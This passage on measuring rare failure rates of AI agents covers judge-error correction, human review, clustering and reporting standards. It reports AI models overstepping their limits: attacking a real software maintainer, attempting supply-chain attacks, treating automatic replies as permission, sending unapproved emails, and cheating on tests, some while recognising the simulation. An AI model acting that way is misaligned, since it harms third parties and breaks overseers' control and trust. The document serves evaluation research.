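The correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so it depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.991 instead of 0.990, the corrected rate would be 0.0021, and if it were 0.989, the corrected rate would be −0.0001. An error of 0.001 in the specificity therefore changes the result by more than the rate we are trying to measure.

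Evaluators have to estimate s and c from a calibration set, a collection of rollouts that both people and the detector have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, it uses the variance

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

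where n is the number of rollouts that only the detector has labelled, and the calibration set has m₀ rollouts without the event and m₁ with it.

With 100,000 rollouts, 2,000 calibration rollouts without the event and 200 with it, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.0025, which is 2.5 times the rate itself. If we treated the sensitivity and specificity as known, we would report a standard error of 0.0004. About 98% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity with only 2,000 rollouts, so adding to the 100,000 would hardly reduce the standard error.

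In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues found that intervals on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while theirs did close to 95% of the time. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) found that intervals on raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of an experiment. When 5% of the responses had reference labels, calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance. The reference labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment measures how well a cheaper judge can reproduce GPT-5's labels, but not how well either model agrees with people.

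For rare events, the correction can require more human labelling than measuring the rate directly. To reach a relative error of 10% in our example, people would have to label about 1.25 million rollouts without the event, even with unlimited detector labels. If they ignored the detector and labelled random rollouts, 99,900 would be enough.

Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels. A judge with sensitivity and specificity both 0.99 meets it only if the true rate is between about 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

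### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the rollouts, and we use the judge's average error in that sample to correct its flagged rate on the others:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other rollouts − flagged rate in the sample).

The original method uses λ = 1. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the variance, so it can give a poor judge little weight. With λ = 0, the estimate does not use the judge at all.

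The table shows the standard errors in our example when people label 10,000 random rollouts and the judge labels an unlimited number.

| Method | Standard error, per 1,000 rollouts |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.32 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.12 |
| PPI | 1.00 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.30 |

Both Rogan-Gladen and the original PPI do worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ does slightly better than ignoring it, reducing the variance by about 7%. If the true rate were 30%, the same judge would reduce the variance by 83%. So a judge can help a lot on an ordinary benchmark but very little in measuring a rare failure.

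The 10,000 labelled rollouts contain only about ten events, so a normal-approximation interval is also unreliable. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines machine predictions with adaptively chosen labels, reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events when labels were limited. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) restricts the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This reduces variance most when labels are scarce, but introduces what the paper calls a minor bias. At a true rate of 0.001, even a minor bias could be as large as the rate.

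Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, provided the calibration set is a large random sample. When they compared the methods on human preferences between pairs of models, the average width of a 90% interval was 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++.

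These comparisons had only 41 to 49 human labels each, and the judges performed poorly. An ordinary 90% interval from the human labels alone would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added little or nothing. The paper's simulations used true rates from 0.1 to 0.9, so they did not test rare events.

### Reusing a calibration set

Rogan-Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the calibration set comes from a different distribution than the test set. Suppose an evaluator deliberately collects examples of a rare failure, so that half the calibration examples contain it. PPI would be biased because it assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both sets, while Rogan-Gladen assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations where the true rate was 0.5 in the test set and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the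 calibration set.

Using one calibration set for several models can reverse a comparison between them, and the sampling interval may not reveal the error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports an example from a set of biology questions on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With a shared calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33.0 points below Qwen using one judge and 21.8 points below using another. Both 95% intervals excluded zero.

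The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one judge, s + c − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen, where a perfect judge scores 1 and one that flags at random scores 0. The correction divides by this number, so when it is small, a small mismatch in the calibration becomes a large error in the estimate. Calibrating each model separately gave Rogan-Gladen intervals more than 90 points wide. The PPI++ estimates of the difference had the right direction but were too large, and three of the four intervals excluded the true value.

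A judge's accuracy can also depend on what the agent does. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges that assessed whether agents had succeeded at web tasks. Sensitivity was 0.84 to 0.88 for the shortest third of the runs, but 0.18 to 0.48 for those that were long or had reached the length limit. An agent with longer successful runs would therefore get too low a score, even after a correction based on the average sensitivity. The comparison doesn't show that length itself caused the lower sensitivity.

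Ameur and colleagues tested a remedy in which people label a random sample of each agent's runs. On a partly synthetic benchmark with four agents, correcting every agent's estimate with the same two error rates gave a bias of up to 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time. With the random human labels, the bias stayed below 0.3 points and the intervals contained the true value about 94% to 95% of the time.

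### When nothing is flagged

Sometimes an automatic check flags nothing, which leaves no count to correct. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and the automatic quality gate meant to catch its mistakes. The gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

With f = 0, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the sensitivity. We could still calculate an upper limit on the true rate if we knew the sensitivity was reasonably high. Zero flags in 100 conversations give a 95% upper limit of about 3% on the flagged rate, so with a sensitivity of 0.2 the true rate would be at most about 15%. But this gate had caught none of the 23 defects, so its sensitivity could have been zero, in which case we couldn't calculate an upper limit.

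The judge model had written a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, yet the gate passed all 125. The developers had connected the gate only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, not to the judge's scores. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed this fault, so an evaluator should run some known failures through the whole detection pipeline.

### Checking the flags and a sample of the rest

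For a rare event, people can check every flagged rollout and a random sample of the unflagged ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats this kind of problem as two-stage sampling, in which an LLM labels every item and people label a subset.

In our example, people read all 1,089 flagged rollouts and confirm 90. This removes the false flags and proves that the event happens. The 90 confirmed events in 100,000 rollouts also give a valid one-sided 95% lower limit of 0.075% on the true rate, because any events the detector missed can only add to the total.

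Checking the flagged rollouts can't give an upper limit, because the detector may have missed any number of events. To get one, people have to read some of the 98,911 unflagged rollouts. Suppose they read 2,000 at random and find no events, which has about an 82% chance of happening here. To combine the two checks at 95% confidence, we allow each a 2.5% chance of error. Flagged rollouts with events then make up at most 0.11% of all rollouts, and unflagged ones with events at most 0.18%, so the true rate is at most 0.29%.

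People read 3,089 rollouts to get this result. If they had read 3,089 random rollouts and found three events, the one-sided limits would have been 0.03% and 0.25%. The detector nearly triples the lower limit but doesn't improve the upper one. Showing that missed events make up less than 0.01% of the unflagged rollouts would take about 30,000 human labels, as many as it would take to show that events are that rare without a detector.

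Each of the 2,000 sampled rollouts represents about 49 unflagged ones, so finding one missed event in the sample raises the estimated total from 90 to about 139. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that people found mistreatment that the detectors had missed in 4 of 29 cases. The paper gives an interval of 5.5% to 30.6% for this rate, with the caveat that the cases came from a few clusters and weren't a simple random sample.

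We can make human review more efficient by sampling more of the rollouts that a risk score marks as suspicious. Each rollout needs a known, nonzero chance of selection, so that an event found in a rollout with a 1 in 50 chance can be counted as 50 events. With a similar scheme, Dobi and colleagues increased the share of rule-breaking items in their samples by 6 to 11 times. But when they relied too heavily on the score in a simulation, the interval became 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring violations had very large weights.

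The human labels can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. One found 15 with defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had missed a defect. Having two people label a random subset measures how often they disagree, but it can't reveal defects that both miss.

### Exact probabilities of a judge's verdict

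Exact computation removes sampling error but not the detector's mistakes. If a judge decides which completions count as the event, adding up the probabilities of all flagged completions gives the exact probability that the judge flags a completion. In our example that is 1.089%, about 11 times the true rate. Deterministic bounds have the same problem, since they are guaranteed to contain the flagged rate but not necessarily the true rate.

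When the event is an exact string, outputs aren't misclassified, because a program can check whether two strings match. The string may still be a poor stand-in for the behaviour we care about, as with the single sentence Jones and colleagues used to represent dangerous instructions.

Human checking works well with exact probabilities when a few completions account for most of the flagged total. People can read the flagged completions, starting with the most probable. The probabilities of the confirmed ones add up to a lower bound on the true event probability, which depends only on the human labels being right. An upper bound is harder, because people would also have to read the unflagged completions or add all of their probability to the bound.

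Searching for rollouts that a judge will flag can also make the judge's mistakes more common. *PROBE* trained a model to provoke rule violations by another agent. For one rule, the number of violations flagged by the judge rose from 133 to 302 during training, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them. Someone who trains a proposal model on a judge's verdicts could therefore get a precise estimate of how often the judge is fooled instead of how often the behavior occurs.

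### Changes in the model or the hardware

Rollouts sampled under one model name may not all come from the same system, because the provider can update the model. The rounding differences that Larsen described can also change a run, even at temperature 0.

Landesberg and Narayan found a much larger effect when they reweighted saved responses. They recomputed the probability of each response under a copy of the model that wrote it. Every importance weight should have been 1, which would make the effective sample size 100% of the responses, but the effective sample size was only 26%. They say that the reliability of recomputed probabilities depends on details of the interface.

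Evaluators can measure some of these changes by repeating a fixed set of prompts on different days and machines. This works for common behaviours, but an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002 requires about 23,500 rollouts in each batch. Someone who controls the weights and software can keep them fixed. Customers of a commercial interface can only report the dates, model version and settings, and they can't rule out an unannounced update. The judge can change in the same way, so Dobi and colleagues keep its version fixed where possible and continue to compare it with human labels.

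### Rollouts that stop early

A rollout that reaches a time or token limit may stop before the event occurs. If users face the same limit, this isn't an error, because the event wouldn't have occurred in use either. If users have a higher limit, the outcome is unknown.

Suppose 30 of 1,000 rollouts show the event and another 50 reach the length limit without showing it. With a longer limit, the observed rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 8%. The evaluator can report both figures, each with its own interval, or rerun the model with a longer limit. Leaving out those 50 rollouts gives 3.2%, but this assumes long rollouts have the same rate as short ones.

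The number of unfinished rollouts can be large. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, Zhang and colleagues recorded 121 in which the ordering agent returned no response. Even a few unfinished rollouts matter when the event is rare. If the observed rate is 0.1% and another 1% of rollouts stop early, counting every unfinished rollout as an occurrence of the event raises the rate to 1.1%.

### Agent runs that share a cause

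Agent runs can fail together because they use the same server, website or code repository. Suppose a website breaks on one day in twenty, and an agent deletes a file whenever it finds the website broken and never otherwise. An evaluator who does all 1,000 runs on one day will observe a rate of either 0% or 100%. The long-run rate is 5%, and neither result's sampling interval will contain it.

An evaluator can measure day-to-day variation by spreading the runs over twenty or more days and treating each day as a cluster. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 repositories. Treating the 400 tasks as independent led to a false claim of a difference in 18.8% of the simulations. Clustering by repository reduced this to 3.5%. If every run shares the same cause, though, the evaluator can't estimate from the data how much the rate would vary without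 it, and can only disclose what the runs had in common.

### Differences between test and use

Test conversations often contain a different mix of situations from real ones. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of large group orders and 1% of simple orders. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 5.5%. If only 5% of real orders are for large groups, the failure rate in real use is 1.45%.

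If situations occur more or less often in the test than in use, we can correct for this by reweighting the results, provided we know how often each situation occurs in use. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test conversations contained too many of the complicated cases that the gate handled worst. They expect the gate to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic, but they hadn't yet tested this on real customers.

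Reweighting only accounts for differences that someone has recorded. Real users may reword requests, have longer conversations or give the agent access to other tools. A model might also behave differently if it can tell it's being tested, and repeating the same test wouldn't reveal this. Where privacy rules allow, developers can measure part of the gap between test results and real use by having people label a random sample of real conversations. Before release there are no such conversations, so developers can only disclose how the test differs from the expected use.

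## Which method should be used, and what should be reported?

An evaluator can usually choose a method by answering five questions in order and stopping at the first method that works, because the early questions lead to methods without sampling error and the later ones to methods that need more checking.

### Five questions in order

1. Do tokens define the event, or does someone have to judge it? Adding up probabilities works best when a program can recognise the event from the tokens alone. For a judged event, write down the definition and have two people apply it to the same twenty transcripts. If they often disagree, stop and rewrite it, because no amount of sampling will fix a vague definition. Then go to question 4, unless the replies are only a few tokens long.

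2. Are token probabilities available? They must come from the right model and reflect the decoding scheme. If the event is a single next token or one fixed text, one forward pass gives the exact probability and the work ends there. Without token probabilities, go to question 4.

3. Can the evaluator add up all the outputs that count, or enough of them for a useful bound? A bound is useful if it settles the decision. If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, a lower bound of 2% is enough to reject the model, however far away the upper bound is. Give up on bounds once they have used as much computation as a large enough sample would need.

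4. Is the expected rate high enough for naive sampling within the budget? This is the default method because it needs no theory of how the event comes about. For an expected rate p, it takes about 100/p rollouts to get a relative error of 10%, or 3/p rollouts without an event to show that the rate is below p. If the budget allows, fix the number in advance and stop when you reach it.

5. Can a rare-event method be checked against naive sampling? Importance sampling and splitting can miss a whole form of the event and still give a narrow interval. Try the method first on a commoner event of the same kind, where both methods work. If they disagree, or if no such test is possible, report the upper limit from naive sampling and say that the rate below it is unknown.

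At some point, more rollouts without an event add too little evidence to be worth running. Kaur compares a failure rate of p with a rate half as high. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones would help more. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's calculation, one campaign that fails to break the model is as much evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless replies when p is 1 in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure them for a real campaign.

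### An email sent without permission: one token

Suppose an agent has one tool for saving an email draft and another for sending an email. A user asks it to draft a reply to a supplier and wait for approval. The agent has read the supplier's message and must choose a tool without reasoning first. The software accepts only a tool name at this point, and the two names begin with different tokens.

The event is that the next token selects the sending tool. One forward pass gives its probability, so the evaluator can stop at question 2. The result might read:

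> From the attached transcript, version 3.1 selects the sending tool with probability 0.0021 (temperature 1, no cut-off, calculated from token probabilities without sampling).

This result doesn't need a confidence interval, but the report should state the decoding scheme. With top-p at 0.95, the agent would never send the email, because the drafting tool has a probability of 0.9979 and would be the only option left.

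An agent can say that sending the email is unacceptable and still send it. Computing the probability that it answers "no" when asked whether sending the email is acceptable would be just as quick, but that is the probability of a different event. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer during a security test. They recreated the situation in simulation and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered, when asked directly, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it went on attacking just as often. Six of the seven models they tested frequently attacked in situations where the models said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

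### The same choice after reasoning

Now suppose the agent writes about a thousand tokens of reasoning before it chooses a tool. The evaluator can't sum over every possible reasoning text, but can sample some and, after each one, compute the probability that the agent chooses the sending tool.

The evaluator decides in advance to sample 2,000 reasoning texts. The probability averages 0.0004 after 1,994 of them and is about 0.95 after the other six, in which the agent wrongly concludes that the user has already approved the email. The overall average is 0.0032, with a standard error of 0.0012.

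Those six texts contribute almost 90% of the estimate, so an interval based on the standard error would be about as unreliable as a Wald interval for six events. The evaluator can instead let the agent make its choice after each text and count how often it sends the email. Counting is almost as precise here, because the reasoning nearly settles the choice, and it allows a Clopper-Pearson interval:

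> Starting from the attached transcript, version 3.1 reasoned and then selected the sending tool in 6 of 2,000 rollouts (0.30%, 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 0.11% to 0.65%, temperature 1, no cut-off). We fixed the number of rollouts in advance and excluded none.

The evaluator can stop here if the highest acceptable rate for this transcript is 1%, but not if it is 0.5%. The six reasoning texts are also worth reading because they show what the agent mistook for approval.

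### The same event in a long episode

In real use, the agent works through a whole task and may send several emails. Someone has to judge from the earlier conversation whether it had permission, so the evaluator goes straight from question 1 to question 4.

The definition needs the most care, because an instruction such as "sort it out with them" may or may not permit an email. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in simulated security exercises with an OpenAI model. Whenever the model asked for permission, the software replied automatically, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most unwanted behaviour in early testing, the model asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, and it treated the automatic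 reply as permission in 44%. A judge who also accepted that reply as permission would find fewer violations in the same transcripts. For the office agent, the evaluator therefore counts every email to an outside address unless the user explicitly approved it.

Suppose the evaluator draws 3,000 tasks at random from the company's June records and runs each once. The agent sends an outside email in 500 episodes. A judge model flags 30 of these as lacking approval, and people read those 30 and confirm 12. Before the run, the evaluator also picked 1,000 of the 3,000 tasks at random to check for violations the judge misses. In 155 of those 1,000 episodes, the agent sent an outside email that the judge didn't flag. People read all 155 and find no further violations.

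The 12 confirmed violations give an upper limit of 0.70% on the rate of violations that the judge catches. No missed violations in 1,000 episodes gives a limit of 0.37% on the rate of those it misses. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, so their sum holds with 95% confidence:

> We ran version 3.1 once on each of 3,000 tasks drawn at random from our June records. It sent an outside email without the user's explicit approval in 12 of those episodes (0.40%). Allowing for violations that our judge model missed, the rate on such tasks is at most 1.07% with 95% confidence.

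If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, this result just fails to meet it. People could read the remaining 315 episodes with an unflagged email, and if they found nothing, the limit would fall to 0.65%. Reading those episodes is probably easier than running thousands more. This check would miss emails that the agent sent by some other route, such as a script, because the count relies on the record of tool use.

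Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 episodes without a violation. The evaluator could try splitting, using stages such as "opens the sending tool" and "fills in an outside address". If splitting can't reproduce a rate near 0.4% on the current tasks, the evaluator should keep the 1.07% limit.

### What a report needs

The last quoted sentence is adequate for a summary, provided that the full report supplies these details:

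| What to state | In the email case |
|---|---|
| Event definition | An email to an outside address that the user has not explicitly approved |
| Model version | Version 3.1, with its system prompt, tools and the dates of the runs |
| Decoding scheme | Temperature 1, no cut-off |
| Prompts and how the evaluator chose them | 3,000 tasks drawn at random from the June records |
| Counts and denominators | 12 violations in 3,000 episodes, one episode per task |
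| Stopping rule | 3,000 episodes, fixed in advance |
| Interval method | Two one-sided 97.5% Clopper-Pearson limits, added together |
| Detector error | Of 30 flagged episodes, 18 were false alarms; people found no missed violations in 1,000 random episodes |
| Exclusions | None; four episodes reached the time limit, which also applies in use, and count as having no violation |

"In extensive testing, the agent sent unauthorised emails only 0.4% of the time" is inadequate because it doesn't give a denominator. The result could be 2 in 500, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 1.25%, or 120 in 30,000, with a limit of 0.47%. The sentence also leaves out which tasks the agent did and what counted as unauthorised. As Kaur points out, changing the test procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed threat or the sampling can alter the rate even if the model stays the same.

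A claim of zero events should include the same details, along with anything the trials have in common. For example, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that the usual upper limit on an AI-text detector's false alarms can be invalid when test documents share an author.

Evaluators should also show how much the exclusions could change the result. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* does this for an experiment comparing agents with and without an attack on their tools. One run without the attack timed out. The attack added 2.00 violations per four tasks if that run counts as harmless and 1.98 if it counts as a violation, so the missing run hardly affects the conclusion. Evaluators who exclude a whole model should explain why. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their analysis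 of the Mythos 5 incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Anyone who quotes a published rate should give its date. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's published scores on the health benchmark HealthBench because the earlier tests had been misconfigured.

### What developers report

*Limits of Statistical Assurance* (October 2026) also audits claims that a model never or almost never did something. The audit covers one claim from each of eight developers, in documents from January 2025 to August 2026.

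| Developer and model | Claim | Count and unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | No successes on one task | 0 of 10 rollouts |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No reverse-engineering tasks solved | 0 of 4 tasks, allowing 30 attempts |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No hacking challenges solved | 0 of 13 challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts each |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Stayed within its safety threshold | No denominator |
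| xAI, Grok 4 | Less capable than a professional | No denominator |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No plausible catastrophic risk enabled | No denominator |
| Microsoft, Phi-4-Mini | 0% defect rate on self-harm | No denominator |
| Mistral | No qualifying document found | |

Even the three claims with counts can't be compared directly, because their units differ. OpenAI's 0 of 10 gives a 95% upper limit of 26% on the success rate for that one task. If Anthropic's four tasks were a random sample, its 0 of 4 gives a 95% upper limit of 53% on the share of similar tasks that the model could solve within 30 attempts. For a single task, 30 independent failures would give a 95% upper limit of 9.5% on the success rate per attempt.

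Four prominent claims in the audit left out the denominator, which readers need to calculate an upper limit. The denominators may appear elsewhere in the developers' documents. The audit also can't show how common poor reporting is, because it covered the earliest suitable document from each developer, with preference given to those that reported a count.

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes a more systematic audit of public incidents and evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 in which agents exceeded their authority or could have done so. The audit checks whether the report of each one includes the information needed to estimate the risk. A fixed rule turns the answers into verdicts, which leaves less room to choose examples that suit the argument.

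Some researchers already report near-zero results well. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) found that agents took a harmful action in 6 of 512 test sessions with a harmful instruction. It also gives the number of sessions per model and the kind of harm in each case, so readers can see that five of the six cases came from Gemini and one from Qwen, which the overall rate of 1.2% would hide. The paper warns that matched sessions aren't independent examples of how harm can occur.

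### What official guidance asks for

Arawjo cites proposed guidelines in which NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute ask evaluators to give confidence intervals and correct for errors by judge models. Arawjo considers such guidance necessary but says it often doesn't recommend methods. Arawjo also cites earlier research that found only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers reported any statistics.

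Close agreement between a judge and people doesn't make the correction unnecessary. Arawjo found that, for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false positive peaked where agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 test items or 15 human labels. That minimum is far too low for rare events, since finding no missed violations in 15 random episodes still allows a miss rate of up to 18%.

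International guidance is still developing. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an international network for AI measurement met in Seoul in 2026 to continue outlining best practice. AISI has released free tools for parts of the job, including HiBayES, a statistical framework for evaluations with several levels, such as repeated runs of each task.

### AISI's rates for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported how often three OpenAI models attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. Souly and colleagues gave the models difficult simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and GPT-5.5 in 0%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra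 ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates for Astra and Sol as 29.2% and 6.3%.

Souly and colleagues describe the scenarios, the stages of an attack, the 200-turn limit and the judge models, which were checked by people. They also disclose that they switched off the safeguards designed to block such attacks. But they give these headline rates without a run count or an interval beside them.

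A count worked out from the design of 100 scenarios with five runs each would be a guess, because some runs may be missing and GPT-5.5 was tested on only some of the scenarios. Souly and colleagues do give counts for a smaller experiment on ten scenarios, in which adding the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced Astra's attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Even there, one denominator differs from the 50 that the design implies. To calculate an interval, readers would need the results for each scenario rather than only a total, because the five runs of one scenario form a cluster.

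The missing run count matters most for GPT-5.5's 0%. If that result came from 50 independent runs, the 95% upper limit would be 5.8%, close to the observed rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 250, the limit would be 1.2%.

The 29% also doesn't apply to security exercises in general. Souly and colleagues had a model write the scenarios and told it what kinds of situation were likely to provoke the behaviour. They note that some runs ended before Astra had finished an attack, so longer runs might have given higher rates. They also suspect that Astra attacked in some runs partly because it had recognised the simulation.

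Other AISI results come with counts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later test of attacks on a simulated company network, in which both models started inside the network because of a setup error. GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. Because AISI disclosed the excluded run, readers can see that the success rate was 11 of 11 or, at worst, 11 of 12. For 11 of 11, the one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is 76%.

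AISI says in its account of the incident involving Mythos 5 that agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The rate per run is 8.2%, and dividing 19 by 122 would nearly double it. The 122 runs cover several models, so neither figure is the rate for Mythos 5, which took 17 of the 19 actions.

GPT-6 Astra looked better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 simulated tasks, about 6 per 10,000, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra looks worse than Sol in AISI's test, but the results don't contradict each other because the two tests used different tasks and counted different events.
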